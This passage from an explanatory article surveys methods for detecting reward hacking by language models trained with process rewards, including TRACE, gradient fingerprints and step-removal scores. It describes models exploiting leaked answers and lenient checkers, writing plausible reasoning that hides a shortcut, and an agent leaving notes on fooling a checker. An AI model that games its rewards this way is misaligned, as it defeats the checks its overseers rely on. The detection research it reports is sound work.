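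A finisher does not have to be stronger than the model being trained. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a 2-billion-parameter finisher was the best choice even for a 9-billion-parameter model. Adding rewards for progress improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone. The analysis also shows that using the model being trained as its own finisher adds nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already makes the same comparison.

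Estimates of progress are also noisy. If a program runs 16 continuations before and after a filler step, and the true chance of success is 0.30 both times, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.16. About a third of filler steps would appear to gain or lose at least that much. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 1,050 continuations at each point. Using a model to predict the chance takes less compute, but a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Pan and colleagues add that sampled estimates can be too pessimistic, so that a search abandons reasoning that might have succeeded.

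Such reruns are impossible for many agents. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an agent cannot take back an email or restore a deleted file to try again. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) likewise notes that researchers cannot reset robots at will.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* instead measures how much more likely each action is under the trained model than under a reference copy. This measure predicted success and failure better than several trained scorers. But it may count reward hacking as progress, because training that teaches the model an exploit also makes the exploit's actions more likely.

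A useful exploratory step can lower the chance of success. Suppose an agent with a 0.30 chance of repairing a program runs a test. Half the time, the test reveals the cause and the chance rises to 0.70. Otherwise, it rules out the agent's best idea and the chance falls to 0.10. The average afterwards is 0.40, so running the test was a good decision, even though it lowers the chance by 0.20 half the time. One run therefore can't show whether an exploratory step was worthwhile. Setlur and colleagues also note that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer, so a step's correctness is a poor measure of the progress it makes.

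### Checking the result, the wording and the cuts

Researchers can start with tests that take little effort and move on to more demanding ones. The obvious first test is to compare the reward with a measure of the result that was not used in training. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems that offered a shortcut, such as a leaked answer. Accuracy on the training problems rose steeply, while accuracy on test problems stalled or fluctuated.

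A gap of this kind shows that the reward no longer tracks the objective, but it doesn't show which steps are responsible, and ordinary overfitting can also cause it. An exploit can also occur without a gap, because the held-out measure may have the same flaw. For example, if the training and test problems both leak their answers, accuracy will be high on both sets.

Rewording the steps, as Tiwari and colleagues did, tests whether the reward depends on style. The test needs the untrained model's solutions as a control, and it cannot detect bad reasoning.

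Researchers can also divide a finished solution into steps in different ways, for example by sentence and then by paragraph. If the reward changes, the model can gain by moving the step boundaries. This test needs no new runs of the model, but it should include the whole reward calculation, because a later stage can restore a bias that an earlier one removed, as normalisation did in ScalePRM. With subagents, the equivalent test is to merge two subtasks or split one, which requires a new run.

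A reward can pass this test and still be worthless, because a scorer that judges only the complete text is unaffected by the cuts even if it judges the text badly.

### Removing a step

A more direct test is to delete or damage a step and see whether the result changes. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested language models' reasoning steps this way. They slightly altered the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original final answer changed.

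The True-Thinking Score is based on two tests of each step. Both alter the numbers in the step, the first with the earlier steps intact and the second with their numbers altered too. The first test shows whether the step is necessary, and the second shows whether it can lead to the answer without reliable support from the earlier steps. The score is the average size of the changes in the two tests.

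Both tests are needed because one step can make up for damage to another. Suppose a solution calculates a result in two independent ways. Damaging only the second calculation leaves the model's confidence at 0.95, so that test alone would suggest the step is unnecessary. But when the first calculation is already damaged, damaging the second lowers confidence from 0.60 to 0.10. The second calculation's score is the average of the two drops, (0 + 0.50)/2 = 0.25, so it does contribute to the model's confidence.

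Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, about 35% from Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. These included some steps in which a model appeared to check its own work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely the same, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. After the researchers trained a smaller model on 300 of the shortened solutions, its average response on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens and its accuracy remained at 88%.

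Decorative steps are not necessarily exploits. Zhao and colleagues did not examine whether a reward had encouraged these steps, and a model can write unnecessary text for other reasons. The score also measures only the size of a step's effect, not whether the step helped or harmed. And a capable model might notice and correct an altered number, which would make a useful step look decorative.

The same method can test a subtask by rerunning the task from a saved point with and without the subagent. If the results are equally good, the subagent was unnecessary at that point, though it may still have saved time.

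### Withdrawing the reward and changing the task

If a behaviour exists only because of an intermediate reward, it should fade when designers remove the reward and continue training on final results alone. They also need to compare this run with one that keeps the reward, because further training can itself change behaviour.

| After withdrawal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The behaviour fades and results hold or improve | It mainly served the reward |
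| The behaviour fades and results get worse | It helped, but the outcome reward was too weak to sustain it |
| The behaviour persists and results hold | It is useful, or it costs nothing |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. For example, an orchestrator could keep creating harmless extra subtasks after the rewards for delegation end. Deleting those subtasks and rerunning the task could show whether they helped.

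Testing a model on new tasks shows whether its success depended on a peculiarity of the training tasks. The test is most informative when the new tasks break a suspected shortcut and change nothing else. The MONA researchers, for example, switched only the nationality in the loan applications. If a model fails on tasks that differ from the training tasks in many ways, it may have learned too narrowly rather than exploited a shortcut.

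The new tasks also need an independent measure of success, since an exploit of the scorer can generalise as well as a real skill. The model that Tiwari and colleagues trained earned high rewards on unseen competition problems because the same flawed scorer graded its answers.

### How early does the model have the answer?

A model can also take a shortcut and then write plausible reasoning that hides it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for these shortcuts by measuring reasoning effort. They assume that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task, so a model that exploits one can obtain the reward after only a little of its written reasoning.

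Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer each time. For mathematics, it samples five answers at each point and calculates their average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. The following figures are invented:

| Share of reasoning used | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
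| Shortcut | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Honest solution | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning. The length of the reasoning can't replace this score, because a model that has taken a shortcut can still write a long explanation.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues deliberately created loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In others, the checker accepted any negative number, and one model learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. To find out which responses relied on a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

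TRACE had a higher F1 score for detecting hacks than a large language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the language model about 0.7. In programming, the scores were 0.6 and below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the training problems had leaked answers, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

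A language model also helped to find a loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and asked the model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem numbers. It did not identify them when the researchers grouped the responses by the reader's verdicts instead.

TRACE can give a high score to a model that isn't cheating but keeps writing when it could already answer an easy problem. The same can happen with multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answer early. If the original model already takes shortcuts, the threshold is too high. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalising high scores in training would teach a model to hide its shortcut until the end of its reasoning, though they did not test this.

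TRACE is also limited to detecting shortcuts to a rewarded answer, while many exploits of intermediate rewards require the model to write more. A model that solves a problem honestly and then splits its solution into 39 steps may still need all its reasoning to find the answer, in which case TRACE would not flag it.

Wang, Pham and colleagues use gradient fingerprints rather than early answers to detect hacks. For each response, a program calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, and compresses this into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two clusters, and an expert (in the experiments, a language model) labels each cluster after inspecting 16 examples. On multiple-choice logic questions, the method reached an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a model that read the reasoning. Another language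 model supplied the correct labels for these questions, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model. The method also worked less well once over 90% of responses were hacks, because it tends to form clusters of similar size.

Reading the reasoning works better if the reader can compare several runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested this on 517 records of programming work. GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the hacks when given groups of runs and 45% when given one run at a time.

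### Three hard cases

An agent that skips a subgoal and still gets the correct result may have found a better method or been lucky. Suppose it has to add up a company's invoices and earns a reward for checking the dates first. It skips the check and gets the total right, but perhaps only because all the dates happened to be valid. A new batch with some invalid dates would show which. The same test works for many of the mathematical shortcuts that Ren and colleagues describe, because a guessed formula may fail when the numbers change.

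Testing the final result cannot distinguish an exploit from genuine progress if the designers want the subgoal for its own sake. A proof can be valid without its planned lemmas, but if the law requires someone to check the dates, skipping the check is a failure even when the total is correct. The designers then have to include the subgoal in the true objective.

**An unexpected but valid method.** AlphaGo's Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", which Go players learn to make only on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, who recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. A judge who scored moves by convention would have penalised it, and an estimate of progress based on how human players would have finished the game might also have counted against it. But AlphaGo could make use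 of the move, and the game's result supported it. No wording or division into steps could have influenced that result. Go players have since adopted the idea, so it also works in new games.

Dharna and colleagues give another example from quantum optics, where an algorithm proposed experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. In such cases, surprise is a reason to test a method independently, because penalising the method immediately would teach a system to avoid discoveries as well as exploits.

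An agent can make real progress on a task it fails. Suppose two agents run out of time while repairing a program. One has written a short test that reliably reproduces the fault, while the other has reread the same files twenty times. Both receive the same outcome reward, so the reward doesn't show which one made progress. Researchers can instead give each agent's unfinished work to a new agent and compare its success rate with that of an agent starting from scratch.

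If 30 of 100 agents succeed from scratch and 55 of 100 succeed with the test, the first agent made real progress. With only 20 agents in each group, the same rates would mean 6 successes against 11, and chance could easily produce that difference. If the rereading leaves the rate at 30%, it contributed nothing the new agents could use, even if the record looks diligent. The new agents must also face the real task and an independent check. Otherwise, the first agent could raise the success rate just as much by leaving a note on how to fool the checker.
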